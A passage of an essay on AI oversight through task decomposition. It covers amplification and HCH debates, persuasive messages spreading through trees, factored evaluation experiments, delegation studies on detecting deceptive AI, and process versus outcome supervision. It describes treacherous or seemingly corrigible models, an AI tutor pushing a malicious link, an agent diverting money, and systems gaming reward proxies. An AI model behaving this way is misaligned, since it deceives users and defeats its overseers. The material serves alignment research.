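Christiano accepts that well-meaning agents can carry out harmful optimisation, and that amplification fails if they do. He thinks the disagreement is about whether people can divide difficult thinking into pieces without losing control of it, and he wanted to settle it by experiment. In 2018 he expected good demonstrations within one or two years. When someone asked about them in 2020, he replied in the discussion of *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* that progress on easier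 questions had been reasonable but much slower than he had hoped.

In the same discussion, one commenter thought that 100,000 scientists working for a week each could plausibly replace one scientist working for a year. Each might need a day or two to absorb the earlier results, which would leave several days to add something. But the commenter didn't think ten million scientists with ten minutes each could replace one scientist with a week, unless they became "human transistors" who ran a computation they didn't understand. Christiano answered that a group can hold a theory that no member holds in full, with different members representing different constraints on it. This helps explain how the group could be capable enough, but Yudkowsky was worried about the group holding a theory that no member fully understands.

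Christiano thinks the danger would come from search. When a problem needs a flash of insight, a tree can instead try enormous numbers of proposals and keep the one its evaluators like best, which may be one that exploits a weakness in them. He hopes to prevent this by making the evaluation much larger than the search and dividing it up as well. Yudkowsky expects that a powerful search for proposals that ordinary people would approve, given a day to think, would end up manipulating them.

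The Alignment Research Center (ARC) sets a stricter condition for methods that check a system for deception by taking it apart. Each piece must be benign and unable to coordinate with the others towards a bad outcome. One way to meet this condition is to examine only pieces that are simple and independent of one another. A single neuron is simple, but its behaviour is correlated with that of other neurons, so checking neurons one at a time isn't enough. Copies of one person in an HCH tree wouldn't be independent either, since they share all of that person's weaknesses.

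### Messages that spread because they persuade

John Wentworth, who compared HCH to an infinite bureaucracy, described how a tree could go wrong even if all its members share the same goal. A copy near the bottom ignores its question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, and gives an argument. If the copy above finds the argument compelling, it passes the message on. Messages compete for attention at every level, and the most persuasive ones get furthest.

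Some invented numbers show how strong this selection can be. A tree with two subquestions per copy and twenty levels has about a million copies at the bottom. Suppose 1,000 of them each send up an argument that half of all readers would pass on, and one sends up an argument that 99% would pass on. If readers decide independently, an argument of the ordinary kind reaches the top with probability

0.5<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.000001,

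while the persuasive one gets there with probability

0.99<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.82.

The chance that even one of the thousand ordinary arguments gets through all twenty levels is about 0.1%. This figure doesn't depend on whether the arguments are true. Truth helps an argument only if readers are better at recognising true arguments than false ones, and even a small weakness for a certain kind of falsehood has a large effect over twenty levels. Copies of one person would also react in much the same way, so an argument that convinced one might convince the whole chain.

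Such a message can be sent unintentionally. Wentworth expects people to reflexively leave out evidence against their own answers, and expects models that imitate people to do the same. An answer looks stronger without its counter-evidence, so it is more likely to be passed on.

Wei Dai had doubted that the failures of ordinary companies would carry over to copies with a shared goal, and had challenged Wentworth to explain what would still go wrong. Another commenter suggested that a tree could spend 90% or even 99% of its effort checking its own work and improving its rules. Wentworth replied that doing this seemed about as hard as the alignment problem.

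The selection argument partly meets Dai's challenge, since it doesn't depend on conflicting goals. But Wentworth didn't estimate how often dangerous messages would arise or how well readers would resist them. Rohin Shah thought the effect could be a major problem for problem factorisation, but saw no strong real-world evidence that it alone made teams not worth using. Christiano counts this kind of selection among the harmful pressures he is struggling with, but thinks there are plausible ways to deal with it.

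Wentworth was then asked about a version of HCH in which the people work in a laboratory and can test many of the subquestions by experiment, and he said he would be a lot more optimistic about that. He thought that without experiments, even copies of himself would have to devote a huge share of their work to staying grounded in reality. He didn't consider this fatal, because people's existing knowledge of the world contains far more evidence than any single experiment could supply. He also expected his copies to watch out for persuasive nonsense, but he distrusted that expectation because most people probably believe that a society of their own copies would do better than existing societies, and most are probably wrong.

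Experiments would help more with some branches of a tree than with others. A copy that claims a tram line will be cheap can look up what similar lines cost. No measurement can settle how much the city should care about future riders, so a persuasive but bad answer to that question could reach the top of the tree.

### What imitation can add

A safe tree may not produce a safe model, because training discards the tree and keeps only a model of its answers. Yudkowsky finds imitation appealing in one respect, because an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the person, while a system trained to win that person's approval might not be.

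Yudkowsky gives the example of a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. A developer can easily test whether the program solves them, but it is much harder to establish that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to transmit phone signals. He calls this the "X-and-only-X" problem. A person who just wanted to solve the cube wouldn't add a hidden transmitter, so a perfect imitation of that person wouldn't either.

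But imitating someone exactly may be harder than outperforming them. A Go program that beats the nineteenth-century master Shusaku would be easier to build than one that plays so much like him that a scholar couldn't tell their games apart. A person is much more intelligent than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. Yudkowsky concludes that an AI able to imitate people exactly would already be superintelligent. Its developers would have to trust it before the first round of amplification, so he doubts the induction's starting point as well as its later steps.

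If the imitation is inexact, its safety depends on how it differs from the original. Yudkowsky would be fairly comfortable with a model that was exactly like Christiano except five IQ points less intelligent, but not with one that merely seemed human to a human judge, because it could have any harmful property the judge couldn't notice.

Yudkowsky also used an example to show that a small average error is weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose a tree sends a quadrillion messages, and an attacker could corrupt its output by changing any one of a billion of them. A treacherous model that made each of those changes with a probability of one in a million would make about a thousand harmful changes per run, yet its predictions for each message would be almost identical to a faithful model's. He estimated that reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 that the model was unfaithful would take about seven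 million comparisons with real people who had each thought for a day.

The estimate was a response to one scheme, in which developers train around a million models and discard those that predict people badly. Christiano thought a better method would need only a small, fixed number of comparisons per bad model. He had lost faith in the scheme for other reasons, and he agreed that a method would be useless if it made AI a million times slower. He thought even a tenfold slowdown was almost certainly too much.

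Rather than rely on exact imitation, Christiano wants the stronger, amplified overseer to examine how the new model reaches its decisions, which he calls informed oversight. The overseer would also search for situations in which the model might behave disastrously. The model could still make many ordinary mistakes, as long as people could recover from all of them. Christiano considers both tasks hard, and says that proof that either was impossible would largely convince him that his approach was doomed.

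Dai found a possible gap in this step of the induction. Even if training ensures that an overseer does well on average, the overseer could still fail on the one model that matters. Christiano proposed devoting about half of the overseer's training to checking the current model, so that repeated failure there would ruin its average. If the overseer then misses a flaw in 10% of checks, developers can check again, but as with voting, repeated checks help only if they don't all miss the same flaw. Dai also asked whether it was enough for most models in the sequence to be safe, since a single dangerous one could do lasting harm.

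### Do small errors shrink or grow?

Christiano expects corrigibility to be fairly easy to learn and self-correcting. A model that checks whether it is really helping will try to find its own mistakes and to make its successor at least as careful. Researchers call this a "broad basin" of corrigibility, because a model that starts anywhere near the right behaviour tends to move closer to it.

The disagreement can be expressed in a simple formula. Let *e*<sub>n</sub> be the error after *n* rounds. Each round adds one unit of new error and multiplies the existing error by *r*:

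*e*<sub>n+1</sub> = *re*<sub>n</sub> + 1.

If each overseer removes a fifth of the existing error, *r* is 0.8 and the total error never exceeds five units. If each overseer's flaws increase the existing error by 10%, *r* is 1.1 and the total reaches about 98 units after 25 rounds. New errors arise at the same rate in both cases, so researchers can't tell the cases apart by measuring how accurately one model imitates one team. They would have to track the errors over several rounds.

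Yudkowsky expects the errors to grow because he thinks deference to people is unnatural for an intelligent mind. He compares it to believing that 51 is prime. A highly intelligent system could perhaps hold that belief and otherwise function well, but it would have to keep avoiding the fact that 51 = 3 × 17. Training on examples of people pretending that 51 is prime would be a poor way to produce such a system. He thinks a model trained to defer to people will similarly find reasons not to as it becomes more intelligent.

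Christiano replied that developers would keep training the model on the situations it encounters, with an overseer that is always slightly ahead of it, so he isn't relying on it to remain corrigible in new situations. He thinks the important question is how much larger a model must be to do its job and also be corrigible on every input.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also draw different lessons from evolution. Natural selection favoured creatures that passed on their genes, yet it produced humans, who care about many other things. Yudkowsky sees this as a warning that a system trained hard for one goal may end up with different ones. Christiano answers that evolution was not directed at preventing this, whereas a breeder could select for a simple trait such as docility and test animals in situations where that trait and its substitutes produce different behaviour. He sees a reasonable chance that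 people could breed docile superhumans with existing methods.

A model might also behave corrigibly only because it expects to gain by doing so, and stop when it no longer expects to gain. One participant in the discussion suspected that the basin of models that merely seem corrigible is much broader than the basin of those that are. Christiano agreed that such a model lies outside his basin, but argued that a corrigible model could not turn into one through tiny losses of accuracy. He thought this would take a distinct change, which overseers would have a chance to detect. The formula above doesn't cover such a change because it treats error as changing smoothly.

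### Short messages and long ones

One way to protect a tree from manipulation is to limit how much each person can read. Saunders distinguished two versions of iterated amplification on this basis. In high-bandwidth oversight, a person has fifteen minutes to a day and can read as much as time allows. In low-bandwidth oversight, a person sees only very short messages from a fixed set, and passes longer material to other copies without looking at it.

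Christiano guessed that a set of 10<sup>8</sup> possible messages would probably be safe and that a set of 10<sup>30</sup> would probably not be. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10<sup>8</sup> possible two-word phrases and 10<sup>28</sup> possible seven-word phrases. These guesses put the limit on message length between two words and slightly more than seven, which leaves little room for blackmail or a seductive philosophical argument.

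Low-bandwidth oversight also leaves little room for ordinary understanding. There are so few possible messages that developers could in principle record a person's response to each one and replace the person with the resulting table. Saunders used this as a test, arguing that anyone who doubts that a large collection of such tables could do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth oversight could.

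Christiano tried a related game with pictures. One player says a picture shows a cat because it has pointed ears, then supports this with a claim about two lines that meet at 60 degrees. The claims get smaller until the players disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may look at. After three rounds, Christiano believed that an honest player could win quite easily, and that a tree could therefore classify pictures by working in the opposite direction. But nobody in such a tree would recognise a cat the way people normally do. He accepted that the tree would translate sentences less well than a person who could read them whole, and suggested that it could consult human translators outside it.

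Saunders concluded that the low-bandwidth version no longer learns from people how to reason, in the usual sense. Its designers must first work out how to reason explicitly, in tiny steps, about matters people normally handle by common sense. They must also define corrigibility precisely enough to tell which ways of splitting a question preserve it. With long messages, designers could leave more of this to a sensible person who sees the relevant facts.

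Saunders warned that people can easily become overconfident by mixing the short-message and long-message versions. The scheme seems workable to them because they imagine sensible people with plenty of context, and they then add Christiano's optimism, which was mainly about the short-message version. Recognising the difference made Saunders more nervous about the approach. Long messages might still be good enough for limited tasks over a limited period, while researchers prepared something safer.

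### Reliability and security amplification

Christiano proposed two further procedures to stop amplification from multiplying failures. Reliability amplification, described in 2016, deals with units that occasionally fail at random. If a task depends on ten units and each has a 1% chance of acting harmfully, the chance that at least one does is about 9.6%, and after a few rounds of amplification failure would be almost certain.

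His remedy extends the three-way vote described earlier. Three units discuss the question, each propose an action, and vote on which proposals they approve of. With a 1% failure rate per unit, exactly one of the three is harmful 2.9% of the time. If the group chose a proposal at random, it would be no safer than a single unit, so the benefit comes from the good units' ability to recognise a bad proposal.

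| When one of the three units is harmful, the group adopts its proposal | Failure rate of the group | Failure rate of a task that needs ten groups |
|---|---|---|
| One time in three | 1% | 9.6% |
| One time in ten | 0.32% | 3.2% |
| Never | 0.03% | 0.3% |

These figures assume that the group always fails when two or more units are harmful. In the middle row, voting makes the task three times safer, but it is still riskier than a single unit was at the start. Christiano's scheme needs voting to remove failures faster than amplification adds them, after allowing for the time units spend arguing instead of working. He thought this quite plausible but not certain.

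Voting is also harder here than in ordinary computing, where every correct machine gives the same answer. Suppose there are 99 good plans and one bad one, and each unit picks a plan at random. If the good units can't recognise one another's plans as good, the group can't reduce its failure rate below 1%. With long plans, the unit whose plan wins may be the only one that understands how to continue it, so the others can't take over if it later fails. The units must also be about equally capable, since a much more intelligent harmful unit could outwit the two good ones.

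Security amplification tries to make it harder to find inputs that cause every copy to fail. Adding copies doesn't protect against these inputs, because an argument that can corrupt one copy of Christiano can corrupt ten. If each round made such inputs ten times harder to find, a weakness that an attacker could find in a thousand attempts would take a billion after six rounds.

Christiano's main candidate for protecting the whole system from dangerous inputs is meta-execution, in which copies of a model break up the messages they read as well as the task. The top copy might pass down the question of why the Roman Empire was so successful. Other copies would then search the available material in tiny pieces, so that no copy would read enough of a dangerous argument to be swayed by it. Christiano thought this could plausibly work, but expected it would be hard to tell whether it had.

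One critic pointed out that meta-execution protects the individual copies better than it protects the system. Since the copies can together carry out any computer program, they could run one whose memory is stored in material they pass along without reading. That program could process a harmful argument and act on it even though no copy had read the argument, let alone been persuaded by it. The copies would be like the person in Yudkowsky's Chinese room, who is safe from manipulation because they understand so little of what the room is doing.

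## Does splitting a task help people check an AI's work?

In HCH and in Ought's relay, people split up the work of producing an answer, which Ought calls factored generation. They can instead let a capable AI produce the answer and split up the work of judging it, which Ought calls factored evaluation. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) illustrates the difference with a request to list every noun in a sentence. In factored generation, participants divide up the search and return a list. In factored evaluation, they receive two candidate answers, such as "dog" and "cat", and decide which is better.

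### Why Ought changed course

Ought switched from factored generation to factored evaluation in March 2019, partly because breaking down any interesting task produced an enormous tree of subtasks. Ought could have kept the trees manageable by letting experts answer for whole branches while an adversary chose which branches people had to expand, but that experiment would already have been close to factored evaluation.

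Checking an answer is also often easier than finding one, as with a sudoku. If an expert or a model can already give a good answer, there is little point in rebuilding it from small pieces. Ought wanted to use models that had learned to do a task as a whole, as long as people could judge the models' output.

The remaining reason was that developers can use judgements of finished answers as a reward in training. Demonstrations give a model examples to imitate, but a model that can't imitate them exactly also needs feedback on which of its imperfect attempts are better, and the judgements provide it.

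The change weakens the original case for safety, which depended on people understanding every step towards an answer. In factored evaluation, an expert can reach the answer by any route, so people are protected only if their check catches bad answers.

Ought tested the idea on album reviews from the music magazine Pitchfork. A judge had to decide what a reviewer thought of an album but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review. One was honest, and the other tried to pass off a plausible wrong answer. The judge could ask up to six questions, and both experts answered each one. A different judge then decided which reply to believe, asking further questions if necessary. The rules guaranteed that quotes were genuine, so the experts could argue about anything except the text itself.

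Ought expected good strategies to emerge as people played, but many of the strategies that participants tried worked only for this game or for music reviews. The trees of subquestions were also still too large. In an extreme case, 22 people completed 195 assignments on 42 subquestions over more than two months without answering the top-level question. Ought then let the two experts agree to explore a single path down the tree and concede everything else. By October 2019, Ought had not shown that judges could reliably identify the honest answer.

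### Judging one step of an argument

Ought (2020) next reported a simpler experiment, in which experts wrote out the whole argument in advance. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure whether the claim was true or false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotes. A second expert added quotes meant to undermine each step.

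Participants who had not read the review saw one step of an argument without the others. Some judged whether a subclaim was likely given the quotes, and others judged whether the main claim was likely if all the subclaims were true. An argument passed only if every step passed.

The method exposed some invalid arguments. Participants did no better than chance when they saw only the claim. But nine of the 25 arguments for false claims had a step that at least about a quarter of the participants judging it thought was less than 25% likely to hold, compared with only one of the 24 arguments for true claims.

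However, people disagreed widely about the same steps, even though each argument had only one to five steps. Ought therefore had to decide how many sceptics it should take to reject a step, and the results depended heavily on that decision. The method judged 69% of the claims correctly with the best settings, which Ought chose after seeing the data, and 67%, 59% and 55% with three other settings. Rejecting every argument without reading it would have been right for 51% of the claims.

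The best settings accepted only one of the 25 false claims, but also only 10 of the 24 true ones. They used roughly the lowest rating that any judge gave a step, so one very sceptical judge could get an argument rejected. Each argument received about 32 judgements, which created many chances for this to happen.

The mistakes are more informative than the percentages. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotes, the reviewer called the characters "rich kids" and "brats", meaning that they were immature adults. Other remarks in the review made their age clear, such as a mention that one had graduated from college, but these were scattered and hard to condense into a short rebuttal.

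Another false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer discussed the film's politics and was excited that it was spreading. Both seem to support the claim, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. Judges missed this gap, and the second expert couldn't point it out because rebuttals had to be quotes, and no quote could show that evidence was missing. In one mid-range setting, judges overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine false claims they accepted.

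True claims failed for a related reason. A reviewer may spend two paragraphs describing the scenes that make a film avant-garde without using the word, and no short quote conveys the effect of the whole passage. Ought thought that larger trees and rebuttals in the second expert's own words would help, and it hoped eventually to check claims about whole collections of books. But Ought had finished its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019 and went on to build Elicit, a tool for forecasters, so the experiment doesn't show whether deeper trees would have been more accurate.

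### Two early studies with language models

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI tried a similar idea by training GPT-3 to summarise novels. A fixed procedure cut each book into passages, so nobody had to decide how to divide the task. The model summarised the passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. At each level, people wrote example summaries or chose the better of two, and the model trained on their choices. The model also saw its summaries of earlier parts, to preserve some context.

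The people giving feedback had not read the books. Having them read a whole book for each judgement would have cost more than fifty times as much. The approach produced plausible summaries of books hundreds of thousands of words long, and about 5% of the books got a summary as good as a human-written one. But the summaries often left out important details or missed the broader context. One version of the model, trained only on example summaries, wrote that Barack Obama's memoir "introduces Laura", who has breast cancer, but did not explain who she is or why she matters.

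Wu and colleagues point out that a person can trace a suspicious fact down the tree to the original passage. An omission is harder to catch, because if the summary of one chapter leaves out a murder, someone comparing summaries two levels up has no reason to look for it. Ought found much the same weakness with film reviews.

GPT-3 could read only about 1,500 words at once, so it could handle a novel only in pieces. Current models can read far more, but splitting the task is still relevant to oversight because the people checking the work don't have time to read everything.

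Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) studied a different obstacle to checking in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. The step-by-step reasoning a model writes out, known as a chain of thought, may not determine its answer. For example, if a user hints at a wrong answer, the model may adopt it and write a justification that never mentions the hint, so checking the justification is of little use.

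The researchers compared ordinary chains of thought with two kinds of decomposition, using 1,200 multiple-choice questions and a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3. In one kind, the model wrote and answered its subquestions in a single text. In the other, it answered each subquestion in a fresh context, without seeing the original question.

| Method | Accuracy | Points lost when the prompt was biased | Answers that changed when the reasoning contained inserted mistakes |
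|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 11.3 | 9.6% |
| Subquestions in one context | 85.6% | 16.0 | 28.7% |
| Subquestions in separate contexts | 81.8% | 3.6 | 33.6% |

The last column measures whether the model uses its stated reasoning. If it does, mistakes in the reasoning should often change the answer. Both kinds of decomposition helped by this measure. But only separate contexts protected the model from biased prompts, and answering subquestions in a single context made it more susceptible to them. The isolation seems to have provided the protection, since a model can't follow a hint it hasn't seen.

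Isolation lowered accuracy by about four points and protected only partly against bias, because the original question, including the hint, was still in the model's input when it chose the subquestions and when it combined the answers. Radhakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that the model could ignore subanswers that didn't fit its bias when combining them.

### Sandwiching

These studies don't show whether splitting helps a person supervise a model that knows more than they do. One way to find out is sandwiching, which tests whether non-experts can match experts when a model helps them. It is called sandwiching because the model is more capable than the non-experts but less capable than the experts. Researchers can measure how well the help works by comparing the non-experts' work with the experts'. They hope the lessons will still apply when no expert can check the model.

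Wentworth predicted that sandwiching would disappoint, because a non-expert working with a model is in a similar position to a business owner writing a contract with a lawyer. The owner may not mention that some customers are abroad, because the owner doesn't know that this affects the contract. The lawyer may not ask, because nothing in the conversation suggests it. Both can answer every question they are asked correctly and still produce a bad contract.

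The main objection is that sandwiching is a testbed, not a method of factorisation. Researchers can use it to test debate, written critiques, or a chat with the model, none of which requires splitting the task. A poor result would therefore count against the kind of help the researchers tried, and a good one wouldn't show that factorisation works. The objection is right, but Wentworth's difficulty remains, because someone has to notice which facts matter whatever form the help takes.

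### Letting the model choose what people check

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, ran an experiment close to sandwiching, with answer keys in place of live experts. They first had 420 online participants answer questions unaided and compared their performance with GPT-5-mini's. The questions came from nine collections and covered science, factual search, long stories, puzzles and detecting deceptive AI behaviour.

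They then tested what they call subtask delegation on the 191 questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, with 59 other participants. GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine subtasks on average, answered them all, and gave its confidence in each answer. A participant had to answer any subtask where that confidence was below 0.8, which was about a fifth of them. GPT-5-mini then combined all the answers into a final one.

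Accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of unaided people on questions about long stories, 18 points higher on very hard expert questions and 10 points higher on factual search. These results come from only 122 questions, because Xu and colleagues used the other 69 of their 191 to adjust their methods. The table shows how many of the 122 each approach got right, using the majority answer where several participants worked on the same question.

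| Kind of question | Questions | People alone | With delegation | GPT-5-mini alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long stories | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Very hard expert questions | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Factual search | 20 | 9 | 11 | 6 |
| Reasoning puzzles | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Deception (three datasets) | 17 | 9 | 0 | 14 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 36 | 46 |

The three gains total eight questions. On the long stories, only 0.5% of subtasks went to people, and delegation scored the same as GPT-5-mini alone. The gain there shows that the model reads long texts better than hurried people do, but it is almost no evidence about whether splitting a task helps people check the model's work.

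The best evidence for delegation comes from factual search, where questions often combine several independent facts, such as the year of one event and the politicians who took office that year. Participants answered nearly half of the subtasks, and the combined system beat both people and GPT-5-mini. But Xu and colleagues had picked these questions because GPT-5-mini was unsure of them. It got only 30% of them right, compared with 87% of the wider set of factual questions.

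On graduate-level science questions, delegation reduced the number of correct answers from six to one. Many of these problems require a solver to consider several constraints at once, such as the symmetry of a molecule and the results of a scan. In some cases, GPT-5-mini answered every subtask with at least 90% confidence, so participants didn't have to answer any, and the final answer was still wrong. For some logic puzzles, it translated each statement into formal notation but never listed solving the puzzle as a subtask.

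The deception results are the most relevant to safety. In their introduction, Xu and colleagues report a change of zero points on all three datasets, but their detailed results show that accuracy itself was zero. Unaided people answered 57%, 17% and 100% of the questions correctly, although these percentages are based on only seven, six and four questions.

Xu and colleagues attribute the failure to how GPT-5-mini split the conversations. In one, an AI tutor secretly tried to get a user to click a malicious link while they discussed gardening. GPT-5-mini produced ten subtasks about weeds, ground-cover plants and keeping cats away. In another, an AI agent moved money to an unauthorised account, and GPT-5-mini produced fourteen subtasks about spreadsheet columns and payment checks. The subtasks covered the content of the conversations, but none addressed the original question of whether the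 AI was behaving suspiciously.

This explanation is convincing for the examples given, and it fits the score. About a third of the conversations in the full datasets were harmless, so even a system that always answered "not suspicious" should get some right. Getting all 17 wrong suggests that many of the final answers didn't address the question.

On the deception datasets, GPT-5-mini's confidence was also an unreliable guide to which subtasks people should check, because it was no better than chance at separating the model's right answers from its wrong ones. GPT-5-mini sent people 4% of the subtasks from the conversations with the tutor and 2.3% of those from the dataset about AI agents.

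### Keeping the purpose in view

Shi, Christ and colleagues reported a larger study with a revised form of delegation in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (October 2026). The model, Gemini 3 Flash, now had to state the overall objective and explain why each subtask mattered to that objective. It measured its confidence by answering each subtask several times and checking how often the answers agreed. It could split unresolved subtasks again, and the participant reviewed the final answer. The study used 3,957 safety-related questions and 416 participants.

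Accuracy on deception no longer collapsed. On the 106 conversations from SHADE-Arena, the dataset about AI agents that may be carrying out a hidden harmful task, people got about 61% right unaided and 71.7% with delegation. This gives some support to the idea that the earlier system failed because it didn't keep track of the question. But Shi and colleagues also changed the model, the procedure and how questions were selected, so the improvement can't be attributed to the stated objective alone. Gemini also scored 71.7% on this dataset without human help.

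Across all the questions, accuracy rose slightly, from 62.5% for unaided people to 64.5% with delegation. But people became worse at correcting Gemini. On questions that Gemini got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Converted to 1,000 typical questions, the results look like this:

| | Right when Gemini was right (634 questions) | Right when Gemini was wrong (366 questions) | Total right |
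|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided people | 493 | 132 | 625 |
| People with delegation | 565 | 80 | 645 |

The second row is a small improvement for someone who only wants correct answers, but it is worse for oversight. People are there to catch what the model misses, and they caught 52 fewer mistakes. Their accuracy on detailed plans for a household robot to do something unsafe fell from 89.7% to 84.9%.

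Before people had help, their errors overlapped less with those of Gemini or Claude Sonnet than the two models' errors did with each other. A person was therefore a more useful second opinion than another model. Delegation made people's errors less independent of the models' errors, which reduced the value of a person's opinion, much as shared assumptions reduced the value of the ten safety studies in the earlier example.

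Part of the reason is that participants had little left to answer and were mostly reviewing Gemini's work. On a set of questions about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it had filled in all of them.

One example from Shi and colleagues shows how this can steer people. Participants chose which of two replies a user would prefer. All three unaided participants chose the reply that ended with a question about a film the user had seen. The three participants with delegation saw subtasks that Gemini had already answered, including whether that reply contained an irrelevant reference ("yes") and which reply was better overall (the other one). All three chose the other reply. The subtasks looked like an analysis, but they mostly repeated Gemini's opinion in pieces. The user had preferred the reply with the film question, although nobody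 could be sure why because the earlier conversation was missing.

Delegation could also mislead people when the model was right. One question asked for a Danish film director born exactly 24 years after a certain kind of musician and 60 years after a film producer. Gemini correctly answered Nicolas Winding Refn, but the three participants saw only its subtasks. Each started from a different fact that Gemini had filled in and chose a different wrong director. One had seen the right name in the first round but rejected it after more reasoning in the second.

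Shi and colleagues recruited people for each condition in separate studies and have no record of assigning them at random, so the groups in these comparisons may have differed in other ways. The SHADE-Arena answer key also seems to record whether the AI's hidden task succeeded rather than whether its behaviour was suspicious. Still, delegation does not seem to be the only method that leads people to correct fewer of the AI's mistakes. When participants instead saw several candidate answers from Claude Sonnet, their accuracy on the questions it got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%.

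Shi and colleagues suggest asking people for their own judgement before showing them any advice. They also point to earlier work in which people relied on a model more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence but not its verdict. Delegation could use both ideas by leaving the subtasks blank. Shi and colleagues want researchers to test such methods on answers where the model is confident and wrong, since a system that sends people only the uncertain parts may never show them those mistakes.

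## Is it better to train on each step or on the final result?

The people in these studies judged the work of models that had finished training. Developers who use such judgements to train a model have to decide whether to reward only the final result (outcome supervision) or each step of the work (process supervision).

Process supervision depends on problem factorisation, because somebody has to divide the task into steps that a person or a model can judge one at a time. Outcome supervision needs no such steps, so a developer can train one system on the whole task and let it find its own method.

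### One problem scored both ways

Trams leave a stop every 12 minutes, the first at 6:00 and the last at 8:00, and each holds 50 people. How many people can they carry? The table shows three attempts at an answer.

| Step | Solution A | Solution B | Solution C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes from first tram to last | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Gaps between trams | 120 ÷ 12 = 10 | 120 ÷ 12 = 11 (wrong) | 120 ÷ 12 = 10 |
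| Number of trams | 10 + 1 = 11 | same as the gaps, so 11 (wrong) | 10 + 1 = 11 |
| People carried | 11 × 50 = 550 | 11 × 50 = 550 | 11 × 50 = 505 (wrong) |
| Outcome reward | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Steps that earn a reward | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. Outcome supervision rewards B as much as A, so it reinforces both of B's mistakes, which happen to cancel out. It gives C no reward, although C's only error is a slip in multiplication. Process supervision handles both cases correctly, but somebody has to check twelve steps, while outcome supervision requires only the correct answer, 550.

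Lucky cancellations like B's don't often repeat. Over thousands of problems, sound reasoning gets the outcome reward more often than unsound reasoning, so outcome supervision can still teach a model to reason well, provided there is a reliable way to score the answers.

### The case for supervising steps

In Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun point out that people often trust results they haven't been able to test. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because its parts and deployment plan were well understood. Similarly, someone deciding whether to take iron supplements can search for studies, check whether each was a randomised trial with participants like them, discard those that weren't, and summarise the rest. A developer could train a model on each of these steps without learning whether the supplements helped.

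Stuhlmüller and Byun think AI trained on each step would be better at the tasks where help matters most. Nobody can collect enough results to train a model on thirty-year forecasts or AI policy, but there is plenty of data on how long people watch a video. If developers train only on results, AI will improve fastest at whatever gives quick feedback, including persuading people in short conversations.

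The other argument for training on each step is that it is safer. A score for the final result is only a proxy for what people want, and a capable system trained on that score will eventually compromise a sensor or corrupt an institution if that is an easier way to raise it than doing the work. If each part of a system has a job that people understand and learns only to do that job, the system has no final score to maximize.

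Dividing a system into parts isn't enough to get this benefit. MuZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, contains three networks, and one of them looks like a model of how the game unfolds. But DeepMind trained all three together to earn high rewards, so this network may not represent the game in a way a person would recognise. The same could happen to a team of AI agents with job titles such as "researcher" and "critic" if developers train them on their joint results.

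Ought concedes that a developer could almost always improve a system on any single measure by training the whole system on that measure. The parts would then gradually lose their separate meanings. Stuhlmüller and Byun hope that a system built from understandable steps would resist this, because one part would review proposed changes and reject any that made the other parts harder to understand. A reader replied that the people running such a system would be under strong pressure to improve its results and would have no reason to include that reviewer. The same reader thought modular systems might win because they are cheaper. A robot arm company, for example, could buy a general vision network and a general movement network and share the cost of training them with their other users.

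Another reader doubted that understandable steps make a large system safer at all. Someone who knows what result a network was trained to produce, and in what setting, may be able to predict its failures better than they could predict those of an equally capable program with thousands of lines of code. On this view, people should spend their limited time specifying the result more carefully. The objection has some force for systems that work in familiar settings, but it is weaker for policy advice, where nobody knows how to specify the result.

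### The case for supervising results

The best-known argument on this side is *The Bitter Lesson* by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019) looks back on seventy years of AI research and concludes that general methods that exploit computation are ultimately the most effective, by a large margin. Researchers tend to build their own knowledge of a subject into their programs, which helps for a few years. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and simpler methods that can use more of it overtake those programs. In chess, for example, programs that relied on massive search beat those that tried to encode human understanding of the game.

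A hand-made decomposition relies on the kind of human knowledge Sutton distrusts. Someone who tells a model to compare transit systems by usefulness, then cost, then risk has fixed a method that may not be the best. Sutton's lesson applies less clearly to a decomposition the model learns to choose, since more computation could improve that too. His examples also come from fields with a clear score, such as chess, so they are poor evidence about tasks whose results nobody can judge.

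Training on results can also lead to methods that no supervisor would have specified. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played Move 37, which experts watching first thought was a blunder and later considered brilliant. If Go masters had graded each move during training, the program would probably have learned not to play it.

But the rules of Go define winning exactly. When a reward may be faulty, a strategy that nobody understands could be a real advance, like Move 37, or it could exploit the fault, and the people in charge may be unable to tell which.

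Competition adds to the pressure to train on results. If supervising steps makes a model less capable, a company that does it will fall behind one that doesn't. Ought observed in 2022 that DeepMind and OpenAI already had better tools for training on results than for collecting feedback on steps, and that their researchers tended to prefer training on results even where doing so worked less well. The strength of the pressure depends largely on how much process supervision reduces performance.

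### What experiments with mathematics found

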